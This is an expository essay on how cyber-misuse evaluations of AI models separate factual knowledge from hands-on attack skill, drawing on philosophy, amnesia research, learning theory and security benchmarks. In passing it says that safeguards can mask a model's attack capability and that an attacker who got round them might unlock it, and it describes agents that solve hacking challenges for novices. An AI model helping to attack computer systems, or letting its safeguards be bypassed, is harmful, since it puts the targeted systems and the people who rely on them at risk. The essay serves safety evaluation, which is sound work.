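# Knowing About Attacks and Carrying Them Out: Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in AI Cyber-Misuse Evaluation

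## The distinction and the claim to be tested

Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts and concepts that a person can state. Procedural knowledge, or procedural skill, is knowledge that a person shows by performing a task successfully. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous a similar distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) use the distinction to ask whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contributes facts or skill when it helps someone attack a computer system.

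In everyday computing, people often have declarative knowledge without procedural knowledge, or the reverse. One example involves the protocol that gives a laptop an address when it joins an office network. An employee can explain that the laptop broadcasts a request, a server offers an address, and the loan of that address runs out after a set time, but she may not know where to begin when a laptop will not connect. A technician checks the lights on the socket, swaps the cable, makes the laptop request a new address and has it working in five minutes, without knowing which messages the laptop and server exchanged.

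The distinction between knowing about a task and being able to do it is familiar to teachers of networking. In *Beyond multiple choice*, Zainol, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional assessments often miss students' ability to find and fix faults, and they explored using a network simulator to test it. In *Learning to Troubleshoot*, a review of research on troubleshooting in general, Jonassen and Hung (2006) cite a study in which students' theoretical knowledge did not predict how well they found faults. Jonassen and Hung still consider such knowledge necessary for beginners.

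A written procedure is a text that describes the steps of a task, such as a checklist taped above the technician's desk. Someone who has the checklist cannot necessarily do the job. Jonassen and Hung note that flowcharts often get a novice through simple faults but do not produce competent troubleshooters. One reason is that an instruction like "check that the cable works" helps only a reader who can tell a working cable from a dead one. Another is that no checklist lists every fault.

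Knowledge of a checklist's contents is declarative, because a person can memorise and recite them. People mistake it for skill because both concern procedures. This confusion appeared in research on physics teaching before it spread to AI. *Probing physics students' conceptual knowledge structures through term association* describes a category named "operational and procedural knowledge" that covers what students can state about operations, and concedes that the wording is unfortunate. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024) equates procedural knowledge with knowing how, then supplies it to language models as text after the question. In *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), a study of a model solving security exercises, "procedural knowledge" means documents placed in front of the model, while the model and its tools stay the same. Such an experiment varies only the instructions, so it can show whether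 they help but not whether skill matters.

The physics paper also uses a stricter definition, in which procedural knowledge is tacit, meaning that a person can demonstrate it but not state it. Successful performance is a looser test, since many technicians can both repair a connection and explain the repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* likewise treats the philosophers' distinction and the psychologists' as overlapping but not identical. For machines, the looser test has the advantage that an observer can see whether a model completed a task without first deciding what, if anything, the model has in place of tacit knowledge.

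### What a cyber-misuse evaluation is for

A cyber-misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help someone attack computer systems. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Many large developers publish a safety framework that sets thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the company promises further testing or protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes where the Forum's member companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, agree on these thresholds.

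A high score is not necessarily bad, because a model that can find a weakness for an attacker can also find it for an engineer who wants to patch it. Capability is also not the same as risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that an assessment must also consider whether attackers would adopt the model and how much harm they could then do.

Uplift is the improvement in what a person can achieve with AI, compared with the same kind of person without it. A person without AI still has search engines and public tools, so a model that repeats what they already offer adds little. Organisations use the word loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has applied it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK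 AISI) has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, which involves no human.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster or on a larger scale. An expert who already has every skill an attack requires can still gain a great deal of throughput uplift.

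Much of the concern is about novices, people with little or no training in security, but the definition varies between documents. In the company thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected, Amazon refers to a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, while several of Microsoft's levels refer to a low-skilled actor. A finding about novices in one study may therefore apply to people whom another study would class differently.

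An attack chain is the ordered series of stages from choosing a target to achieving the attacker's goal. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages, beginning with reconnaissance (learning about the target) and ending with "actions on objectives" (doing what the attacker came to do). A bottleneck is the step or resource whose improvement would most increase the attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has three independent stages, and the attacker gets through two of them nine times in ten but the other only one time in ten. The attack succeeds about 8 times in 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081). The hard stage is the bottleneck, because getting through it two times in ten would double the overall success rate to about 16 in 100, while making one of the easy stages certain would raise it only to 9 in 100.

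Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck in a related way, as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker, and they judge those hurdles by time, effort, knowledge and scalability. Knowledge is only one of these criteria, so a bottleneck may instead come from a lack of patience or money, in which case neither facts nor skill will help much.

The simplest way to test a model is to ask it questions about security. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge requires the model to recover a hidden string of characters from a deliberately vulnerable system as proof of success. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete many steps in sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describe it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary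 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report on a model from Moonshot AI. The attacker starts with a foothold, so the exercise leaves out the earlier part of the attack chain. It also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In CTFs and ranges the model usually works as an agent, meaning it uses tools, sees the results and acts again without a person directing each step. Its scaffold is the software that gives it those tools, along with memory and a working loop. A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what it shows in a particular test. Safety measures can widen the gap too, since evaluators learn little about whether a model can do a task when it refuses to try. For this reason UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched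 off.

### Four premises

The idea that skill, and not information, is the thing to watch for in AI-assisted attacks rests on four premises:

1. Facts and skill come apart, so that a person or a model can have much of one and little of the other.
2. Evaluations can measure the two separately.
3. Would-be attackers lack skill more than they lack facts.
4. AI therefore adds danger mainly where it supplies skill.

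Amazon used this argument in 2025 when deciding whether its model Nova Premier was safe to release. The model answered security questions better than its predecessor but did not solve more CTF challenges. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) concluded that the model's greater declarative knowledge had not made it more capable of carrying out real attacks, and they judged it safe to release.

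Psychological experiments on learning and practice, and studies of patients who can acquire one kind of knowledge without the other, provide evidence that factual knowledge and skill are separable in people. The nearest equivalent for models is a comparison like Amazon's between scores on questions and scores on tasks. A single comparison of this kind proves little, because the tasks may have been harder than the questions, in which case a model with one general ability would produce the same pattern.

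Whether evaluations can measure declarative and procedural knowledge separately depends on how the tests work. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and OpenAI gave early advice on this in a joint paper. According to the university's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models*, the paper proposed testing theoretical knowledge from textbooks, practical knowledge in self-contained problems, and applied knowledge in open-ended situations. Sam Perl, a co-author, granted that a model might know a lot but asked whether it could use that knowledge "correctly in the right order".

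Declarative and procedural knowledge are harder to separate than the labels suggest. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) divides 345 points of security knowledge into factual, conceptual and procedural ones, and finds models weakest on the procedural. But it also finds that models do very well on some procedural points, which it attributes to fixed syntax and simple logic that appear often in training text. A model may answer such items from memory. Hands-on tests have the same weakness when the solution to a challenge is public, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges for CTFs.

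Failures are ambiguous as well. Krishna and colleagues examined individual attempts and found that Nova Premier often outlined a sound approach but did not complete it. A content filter stopped it in one case, and they suspected that safety training explained several others. If a filter or training stopped the model, the unfinished attempts do not show that it lacked the skill to complete them, and it might do so for an attacker who got round the safeguards.

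The premise that attackers lack skill more than facts is a claim about people, so no test of a model alone can establish it. The relevant evidence comes from risk models that estimate where attacks fail, from records of real attacks, and from trial participants who work without AI, whose failures show what they were missing. The premise also needs a measure. Given the definition of a bottleneck, the sensible measure is whether a given amount of added skill would raise success more than a given amount of added information. Sometimes the information would help more. In *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid*, a study of operators diagnosing faults, a simple aid that made up for missing knowledge of the system raised correct solutions from 62 to 89 per cent.

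Even if attackers mainly lack skill, the main danger may not come from AI that supplies skill directly, because people can turn facts into skill through practice. A chatbot that only explains things might slowly produce competent attackers. Trials that give AI to only some participants can test this, as can experiments that change what information a model receives. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports RAND's trial for UK AISI, suggests that AI may also help by increasing motivation, which is neither declarative nor procedural knowledge. Novices seemed to gain most on the opening questions of each challenge, which the researchers attributed to some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

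### Two readings of "skill is the bottleneck"

The claim that "procedural skill is the bottleneck" can mean that the human attacker lacks the skill or that the AI model lacks it. Writers easily switch between these meanings because for some years both seemed true.

The Frontier Model Forum finds that most company frameworks already contain some version of two separate thresholds, one for a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks and one for a system that carries out an attack from start to finish with no human involved. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* makes the same division, using the terms "uplift risk" and "autonomy risk". The two risks also require different evidence. RAND's trial, with 157 participants, is evidence about what people can do with help, while Amazon's CTF results are evidence about what a model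 can do and do not by themselves show what its users lack.

The answers can differ because of delegation, which means having an agent perform a task instead of taking its advice. If a novice has a chatbot that gives excellent explanations but cannot operate a computer, he has to turn each explanation into action himself, and his lack of skill limits the result. With an agent that can do the work, he may succeed without becoming more skilled. Something similar happened before AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that unskilled attackers have long relied on malicious code prepared by better programmers. An agent can write such code on request.

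The answers can also change with time, and the model's side changes faster. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each generation outperformed the one before on simulated networks. Using more computation on an attempt also improved the results and required no technical sophistication from the operator, so an operator could make up for some missing skill with money.

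RAND's work shows how quickly the two readings can diverge. In the trial, which ended in January 2026, nearly all participants failed the harder challenges with or without a chatbot. When Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to an agent, using models available in April 2026, it solved each in under an hour with little guidance. The retest changed both the models and how they were used, so it does not show how much of the difference came from better models and how much from letting them act. A person still had to install the agent and step in when a process hung. This also takes procedural skill, though of a much more common kind.

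## What psychology found about facts and skills

Philosophers and psychologists both came to see knowing facts and having a skill as separate abilities. Philosophers argued about what knowing how to do something consists of, while psychologists studied patients who had lost one of these abilities and kept the other, and timed learners as they practised.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the doctrine that people act intelligently only because they first consider true propositions about what to do. He imagined a clever chess player teaching a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he could think of. The opponent might learn them all by heart and still play badly, because he might not recall the right maxim when he needed it, or might not see how it applied to the position in front of him.

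A defender of the doctrine could answer that the bad player lacks one more piece of information, namely how to apply the maxims. Ryle's regress is meant to show that no extra piece of information will do:

1. Suppose that a person acts intelligently only if she first considers a proposition about how to act, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that she can do intelligently or stupidly, since she may pick a maxim that does not fit the case.
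3. By the supposition, she can consider the first proposition intelligently only if she has already considered a second one, about how to choose or apply the first.
4. The second proposition requires a third, the third requires a fourth, and so on without end, so she can never begin to act.
5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle used a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to illustrate the difference between knowing facts and having a skill. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows from the premises. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but he still does not see that the conclusion follows. For Ryle, the pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference, and learning more facts will not give it to him.

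The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they stop the regress by arguing that only intentional acts require know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. Considering a proposition need not be intentional either. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without deliberately thinking about it.

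Their positive case comes from grammar. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper means knowing a proposition that answers the question of where to find one. They hold that Mary knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way.

An obvious objection is that a learner can have this knowledge and still be unable to swim. Her instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell her that she could swim in that way too, and she can believe him. Stanley and Williamson answer that she does not grasp the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about a task that guides someone in doing it. Critics find the phrase obscure, and one of them, John Koethe, worries that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain.

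Carlotta Pavese, who also defends the propositional view, tries to clarify the phrase by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations small enough that the machine can already perform each one. On her account, a person represents a task practically when she represents it through instructions she can carry out. So the technician's checklist is practical only for a reader who can already carry out its steps.

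Other philosophers reject the reply to the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that Stanley's later suggestion, that automatic mechanisms end the regress, cannot yield an adequate account of skilful action. Julia Tanney raises a more basic objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, where she argues that Ryle used his two phrases in a technical sense and never meant them as names for two states of knowledge. Stanley and Williamson have also changed their position. In *Skill* (2017), they hold that knowledge depends on skill, as when a wine-taster knows through his skill at tasting that the glass in front of him is a Bordeaux.

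This dispute matters little to test designers. Both sides accept that the learner at the poolside may have been told something true about how to swim and still be unable to do it. They disagree over whether she lacks a separate kind of knowledge or another way of grasping the same proposition, but she would fail a swimming test either way.

### What amnesia spares

The best-known psychological evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to control his severe epilepsy. Afterward, H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events.

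The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while he watched his hand only in a mirror. Most people find this hard at first because the mirror reverses their movements. Over three days H.M. became faster and made fewer errors, although he did not remember doing the task before. Milner reported no comparison group. In later experiments on other movements, H.M. started out worse than healthy volunteers but still improved.

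*Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) compared patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease to healthy people on mirror tracing. The patients remembered little of the sessions, but they learned the skill and kept it from one day to the next as well as the healthy people did. They could also trace a different pattern, so they had learned more than the movements for one shape. H.M. kept the skill for about a year.

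In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire used a reading task to address the objection that movement skills such as tracing might be a special case. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, a review by Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), describes the study. The participants were eight patients with amnesia and six people with normal memory. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually through alcoholism. Three had memory loss from electroconvulsive therapy and one had a brain injury.

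The participants read aloud groups of three nouns in mirror writing on three consecutive days, and again 13 weeks later. Half the groups were repeated and half were always new. Faster reading of new words shows skill at reading mirror writing, while an additional gain on the repeated words can come from remembering those words. The patients improved on new words about as quickly as the other participants and still had the skill after 13 weeks, but they gained less from repetition and were poor at recognising which words they had seen.

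Results like these do not yet establish two memory systems, because mirror reading may be easier than recognising words. Mild damage to a single system would then spoil recognition and leave mirror reading intact. Amazon's comparison of Nova Premier's scores on questions and on hacking tasks has the same weakness. Psychologists address it by looking for patients with the opposite pattern. Oudman and colleagues report that Maryanne Martone's team found such patients in 1984, when it tested mirror reading in eight people with Korsakoff's syndrome and ten with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The Korsakoff patients learned to read mirror writing at a normal rate but did not recognise the words. The Huntington's patients recognised the words but did not learn the skill at a normal rate. Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain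 both patterns, because the easier task would have to be a different one for each group.

The separation between facts and skills is less clear in tasks that demand more thought. In one study, a Korsakoff patient spent seven sessions learning a method for squaring two-digit numbers. He came to apply it as fast as healthy people, but he could not state it when asked or handle exceptions to it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. On a version that needs at least 31 moves, patients with amnesia did not improve as healthy people did. One patient learned a seven-move version as quickly as healthy people. Breaking into a network involves planning, dead ends and exceptions, so it is more like the long version of the puzzle than like tracing a star, the kind of task for which the amnesia studies most clearly support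 a split.

Some researchers doubt the split between facts and skills even for movement. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he traced the star, and used them while he worked even though he forgot them afterwards. They also cite Shumita Roy and Norman Park's experiment, in which patients with amnesia learned to use unfamiliar tools. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools to them again each day. A tennis player who had to be told before each match what a racket is for would not count as skilled. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that such patients acquire "motor acuity", or smoother and more precise movement, and that skill requires both acuity and a growing knowledge of facts about what to do and when.

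A later patient, L.S.J., fits this account. She had lost a great deal of factual knowledge, including which artists had made famous works. But Emma Gregory and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, found that she had kept facts related to her own skills in art, music, flying and driving. This suggests that amnesia does not neatly destroy facts and spare skills. L.S.J. is a single case, however, and many of the other studies were small and some had no control group. Together, they show that people can improve at a task without remembering that they practised it, but not that anyone becomes skilled at a complex task without using facts.

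### How practice turns facts into skill

Psychologists who study healthy learners describe skill learning as starting with facts. In the 1960s the American psychologist Paul Fitts divided the process into three stages, which most drivers have passed through. In the cognitive stage, learners work out what the task requires, often by talking themselves through the instructions. In the associative stage, they repeat the task, drop actions that don't help and make fewer mistakes. In the autonomous stage, they can perform it with little attention while holding a conversation.

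John Anderson proposed a mechanism for this progression in his ACT (Adaptive Control of Thought) theory, set out in *The Architecture of Cognition* (1983). In the theory, declarative memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds condition-action rules, also called production rules, of the form "if the goal is X and the situation is Y, then do Z". When a rule's condition matches the situation, the rule can apply without the person having to recall any fact.

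A beginner stores the instructions for a new task as facts. She has no rules specific to the task yet, so she relies on general rules for following instructions. For example, a trainee on an office help desk might have a manual with two instructions for a laptop that will not connect: check the light on the socket, and swap the cable if the light is off. At first she has to recall each instruction, hold it in mind, work out what it means for the laptop in front of her, and then act. She is slow, and she makes mistakes when she loses her place.

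Practice removes this work through what Anderson called knowledge compilation, which has two parts. Proceduralisation builds a fact into a rule. After fixing enough laptops, she looks at the socket whenever one will not connect, without retrieving the sentence from the manual. Composition merges rules that regularly follow one another, so looking at the socket, noticing that the light is off and reaching for a cable become a single rule with a single condition.

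Compilation explains why skilled people are often poor at describing what they do, since a compiled rule runs without using the facts that a person can report. The researchers who taught the Korsakoff patient to square numbers thought he could do it because each step led directly to the next, so he did not need to recall the method. ACT also predicts that compiled skill is narrow. A rule leads from a condition to an action but not the reverse, so a trainee who has practised repairing connections may get little better at explaining faults to a colleague. Tests that ask a skilled person for explanations can therefore underestimate her skill.

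According to this theory, people build skills from facts. H.M.'s case is consistent with it. He improved without lasting knowledge of the task, but his short-term memory was intact and the experimenters told him what to do at each session, so he had the instructions available while he practised. The theory therefore explains how a chatbot that only gives explanations could still help a user become a competent attacker. The danger depends largely on how much practice the user needs.

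Psychologists have a formula for the effect of practice. When they average the times of many learners, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, roughly according to the power law of practice:

T = a × N^(−b)

Here T is the time taken on attempt number N, a is the time taken on the first attempt, and b sets how quickly the learner improves. Suppose that the first attempt takes 100 minutes and b is 0.4:

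| Attempt (N) | Calculation | Time (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 × 1^(−0.4) | 100 minutes |
| 2 | 100 × 2^(−0.4) | about 76 minutes |
| 10 | 100 × 10^(−0.4) | about 40 minutes |
| 100 | 100 × 100^(−0.4) | about 16 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 × 1,000^(−0.4) | about 6 minutes |

Every tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by 60 per cent, but each one requires ten times as many attempts as the last. The learner is 24 minutes faster on her second attempt than on her first, but only about four seconds faster on her 101st than on her hundredth.

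Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged the law in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They reanalysed 40 data sets from 475 people and found that an exponential curve described individual learners better. On an exponential curve, each attempt gains the same fraction of the improvement still possible, whereas on a power curve that fraction shrinks with practice. They attributed the power law to averaging across learners. Fast learners make most of their improvement early and slow learners keep improving late, so the group's average curve flattens more gradually than a typical member's.

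The choice of curve affects estimates of how long it takes to become competent. Suppose another learner also starts at 100 minutes and takes 40 at the tenth attempt, but her times follow an exponential curve towards a best possible time of 15 minutes. By the thirtieth attempt she takes under 17 minutes and has almost nothing left to gain. The power law would predict about 26 minutes at that point and hundreds more useful attempts, so a forecast based on it would overstate how much practice she needed.

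Both formulas describe people who can already finish the task, because T is the time to finish it. They don't cover a novice who never completes a first attempt, which was the case for nearly all the participants in RAND's trial on the harder challenges. Help that got such people through one complete attempt could matter more than help that made later attempts faster.

### Tacit knowledge and inert knowledge

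Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made tacit knowledge a subject in its own right. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall steers towards the side she is falling to. For a given angle of lean, the curvature needed to keep her upright is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and nobody learns to ride by studying it.

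People use "tacit" both for skills that nobody has yet described and for skills that no description could pass on. The difference matters for AI because a skill of the first kind stops being tacit once somebody writes it down. Stanley and Krakauer also question whether knowledge that can be put into words differs in any important way from knowledge that can't. They imagine a punch-drunk boxer who can't usefully explain how he fights left-handers but can swing his fists and say "this is how". He can tell what he knows if pointing and demonstrating count as telling. If they don't, then plenty of ordinary factual knowledge can't be told either, such as Wittgenstein's example of what a clarinet sounds like.

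Inert knowledge is the reverse difficulty, in which a person can state a fact but does not use it when it would help. The idea goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who complained in the 1920s that schools filled children with "inert ideas". Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak demonstrated the effect in experiments in the early 1980s. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Roughly one student in ten thought of it unaided. Other students first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, and about three in ten of them solved the problem. When the experimenters told them that the story might help, the proportion rose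 to about three-quarters.

The students got no practice and no new information about rays or tumours from the hint. They learned only that something they already knew was relevant. Inert knowledge therefore makes it harder to infer a lack of skill from failure at a task. Someone who answers questions well but fails in practice may need hundreds of attempts, or may need only one well-timed reminder, which a chatbot can easily provide. The same ambiguity arises with language models, since changing the prompt sometimes brings out an ability that the model did not show before. In that case, the earlier failure is part of the elicitation gap and is not evidence of missing skill.

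### What carries over to language models

A language model learns first from text. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) uses Anderson's theory to argue that text alone cannot make it skilled. People gain procedural knowledge by compiling facts, which requires applying them, and text is a declarative medium that offers no opportunity to do so. A model trained on text should therefore learn descriptions of a procedure without reliably learning the order of its steps or when to stop.

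Chen and Qu looked for this weakness with a benchmark in which models reconstruct and apply the decision procedures of well-known investors. Warren Buffett's, for instance, has six checks in a fixed order, and a company that fails one is rejected immediately. All four current models they tested scored slightly higher on reconstructing procedures than on the preceding level of factual questions. Models had scored 16 percentage points lower on the procedures in an early pilot, but Chen and Qu now attribute that result to the pilot itself.

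Chen and Qu still find a deficit when they use a stricter measure and mark each check separately. The leading models got about 77 per cent of the checks right when reconstructing a procedure and about 60 per cent when applying one to a new scenario. One of these models scored 93 per cent on reconstruction when its answer was marked for overall quality. Chen and Qu call these results preliminary, partly because they had not yet used the same judge for all the models. The comparison is also between two ways of marking, so it cannot show by itself that models are worse at procedures than at facts. Reciting Buffett's checks in order is declarative knowledge, while applying them to an unfamiliar company is closer to skill because investment analysts produce written analyses.

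The argument from ACT is weak in how it describes text. Reading about a swimming stroke is entirely different from performing it, but a programmer's work consists largely of text, and so does much of a network technician's, which involves commands, settings and the computer's output. A model that learns to predict the next line of a working program is also learning to produce working programs, so its training resembles practice more closely than a swimmer's reading does. But the model practices on other people's finished work, much of which leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them.

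Developers also no longer train models on text alone. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and the training process adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, partly on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems that a computer could test. A model trained this way has applied what it learned and received feedback, as the argument from ACT required. Chen and Qu concede this point, suggesting that feedback on each step of a procedure could approximate Anderson's compilation and proposing it as a remedy for the weakness they report. Their argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that models need some form of practice, and leaves open how much skill a model has after that practice.

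The evidence from patients is even harder to apply to language models. In the human brain, disease or surgery can damage the structures that store new facts and spare those that support mirror tracing. A language model has no hippocampus or basal ganglia. It uses its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, both to answer questions and to operate a computer. We can't infer from H.M. whether facts and skill depend on different weights, the same weights, or different weights only for some tasks.

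To show that a model separates facts from skills as people do, researchers would need to intervene on the model directly. One change would have to remove its ability to answer questions about a subject without affecting its performance on tasks, and another would have to do the reverse. Applying psychology's terms to models does not provide that evidence. The categories in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* describe the type of answer each question requires, and a model may produce every type in the same way.

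## Tests that ask questions

Many of the first security tests for language models used multiple-choice questions, which are easy to produce and which a program can mark. To write them, researchers usually give a language model passages from textbooks, standards and technical guides, and the model drafts questions with one right answer and several wrong ones. Security experts then check the questions. SecEval, released in 2023, has just over 2,000 questions in nine areas, including web and network security. CyberMetric followed in 2024 with 10,000, and researchers often use a human-verified subset of 500.

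Strong models soon answered most of these questions correctly. Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues report in *RedSage* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 95.6 per cent of the 500 CyberMetric questions right and 83 per cent of SecEval's. Once every good model scores near the top of a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell the models apart. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that tests meant to stay hard for years now reach this point within months. Researchers still use some of the older tests. For example, *MiST* (2026), a study of training models for security work, lists SecEval among its benchmarks.

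For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write questions aimed at misuse. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the benchmark covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The cyber questions cover an attack from reconnaissance to what the attacker does after getting in, but concentrate on finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage in many attacks. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put what it knows together in the right sequence. The blog post *LLMs for cybersecurity* goes further, expressing doubt that knowing a default setting of an attack program, as one question requires, has much to do with being able to attack anything.

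The WMDP study also used a method that could show whether facts and skill are separate in a model. Li and colleagues altered the weights of two models to remove hazardous knowledge. One model's score on the cyber questions fell from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent, about the level of guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points. They tested whether the change extended to more dangerous material with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. That test also measured only answers, so it left open whether a model that has lost its facts about hacking also gets worse at hacking.

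Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight security benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* and found that a single choice in the set-up or the marking could move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. SecEval's program, for example, allowed only five tokens (short pieces of text) for an answer, but the service that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The marking program then treated stray letters in the error messages as answers and gave the model 0.3 per cent. With the limit raised to 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 per cent. On another benchmark, the program could read only two of 1,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4. Both were right, and the program ignored the rest, so it reported a score of 100 per cent.

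Even a correctly marked question test leaves out a great deal. *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*, which the SEI wrote with OpenAI and published in February 2024, warned that testing factual recall is not enough. One early study had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, did very well on a common exam in penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a system to find its weaknesses. Jeff Gennari, a co-author, told Carnegie Mellon University that security staff must decide how to use a model for a task and how risky that would be, and that answers to factual questions help with neither. The paper called for practical and open-ended tests as well, but the tools to produce those in large numbers did not yet exist, whereas software could already produce factual questions by the thousand.

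### Sorting knowledge into three types

*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* makes the clearest use of the split between facts and skill. Its benchmark, CSEBenchmark, keeps the multiple-choice format but scores factual, conceptual and procedural knowledge separately. A team from Zhongguancun Laboratory and Tsinghua University in Beijing took three public "roadmaps", which list what aspiring security professionals should learn, and broke them down into 345 points. Two practitioners labelled each point by the kind of knowledge it requires, and a more experienced expert settled their disagreements. This produced 121 factual points, 136 conceptual and 88 procedural. In the team's examples, an expert only has to memorise the status codes that web servers send, but has to understand how encrypted connections work and needs hands-on proficiency with Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

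The team then found a text for each point: brief descriptions and encyclopedia entries for facts, textbooks and reputable websites for concepts, and official manuals or tutorials for procedures. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, listed the topics in each text and wrote five questions per topic. Annotators answered the questions without seeing the texts, and the team found 1,726 faulty questions, repaired 1,308 and threw out the rest. The finished benchmark has 11,050 questions.

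CSEBenchmark's scoring rule is unusually strict. A model answers each question 20 times, five with the right option in each of positions A, B, C and D, and gets credit only if all 20 answers are right. A model that always picked C would score about 25 per cent under ordinary marking but zero under this rule. The rule also heavily penalizes unreliable knowledge. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of giving the right answer each time, independently of its other answers, it would get all 20 right only about 36 per cent of the time. The team made the rule more lenient by trying three styles of prompt with nearly every model and counting the best result for each question.

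A separate program extracted the model's choice from each response. The team checked 4,782 responses by hand and found that the program had read about 92.5 per cent of them correctly. If its mistakes had been random, even a perfect model would have passed only about half the questions, despite the three prompt styles. The best models passed 95 per cent of the factual questions, so the mistakes must have clustered on particular models or kinds of response. These mistakes may account for some of the differences between scores.

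The team tested 12 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall, scoring 94.85 per cent on factual questions, 94.84 on conceptual and 81.83 on procedural. The other 11 also did worst on procedural questions, and the weakest, a small model from Meta, scored 80 per cent on factual questions and 43 on procedural. According to the team, procedural scores are lower because training text often states facts and explains concepts outright, whereas nobody designs this stage of training to teach security operations. This resembles the argument from knowledge compilation that text can describe a procedure but gives no practice in it.

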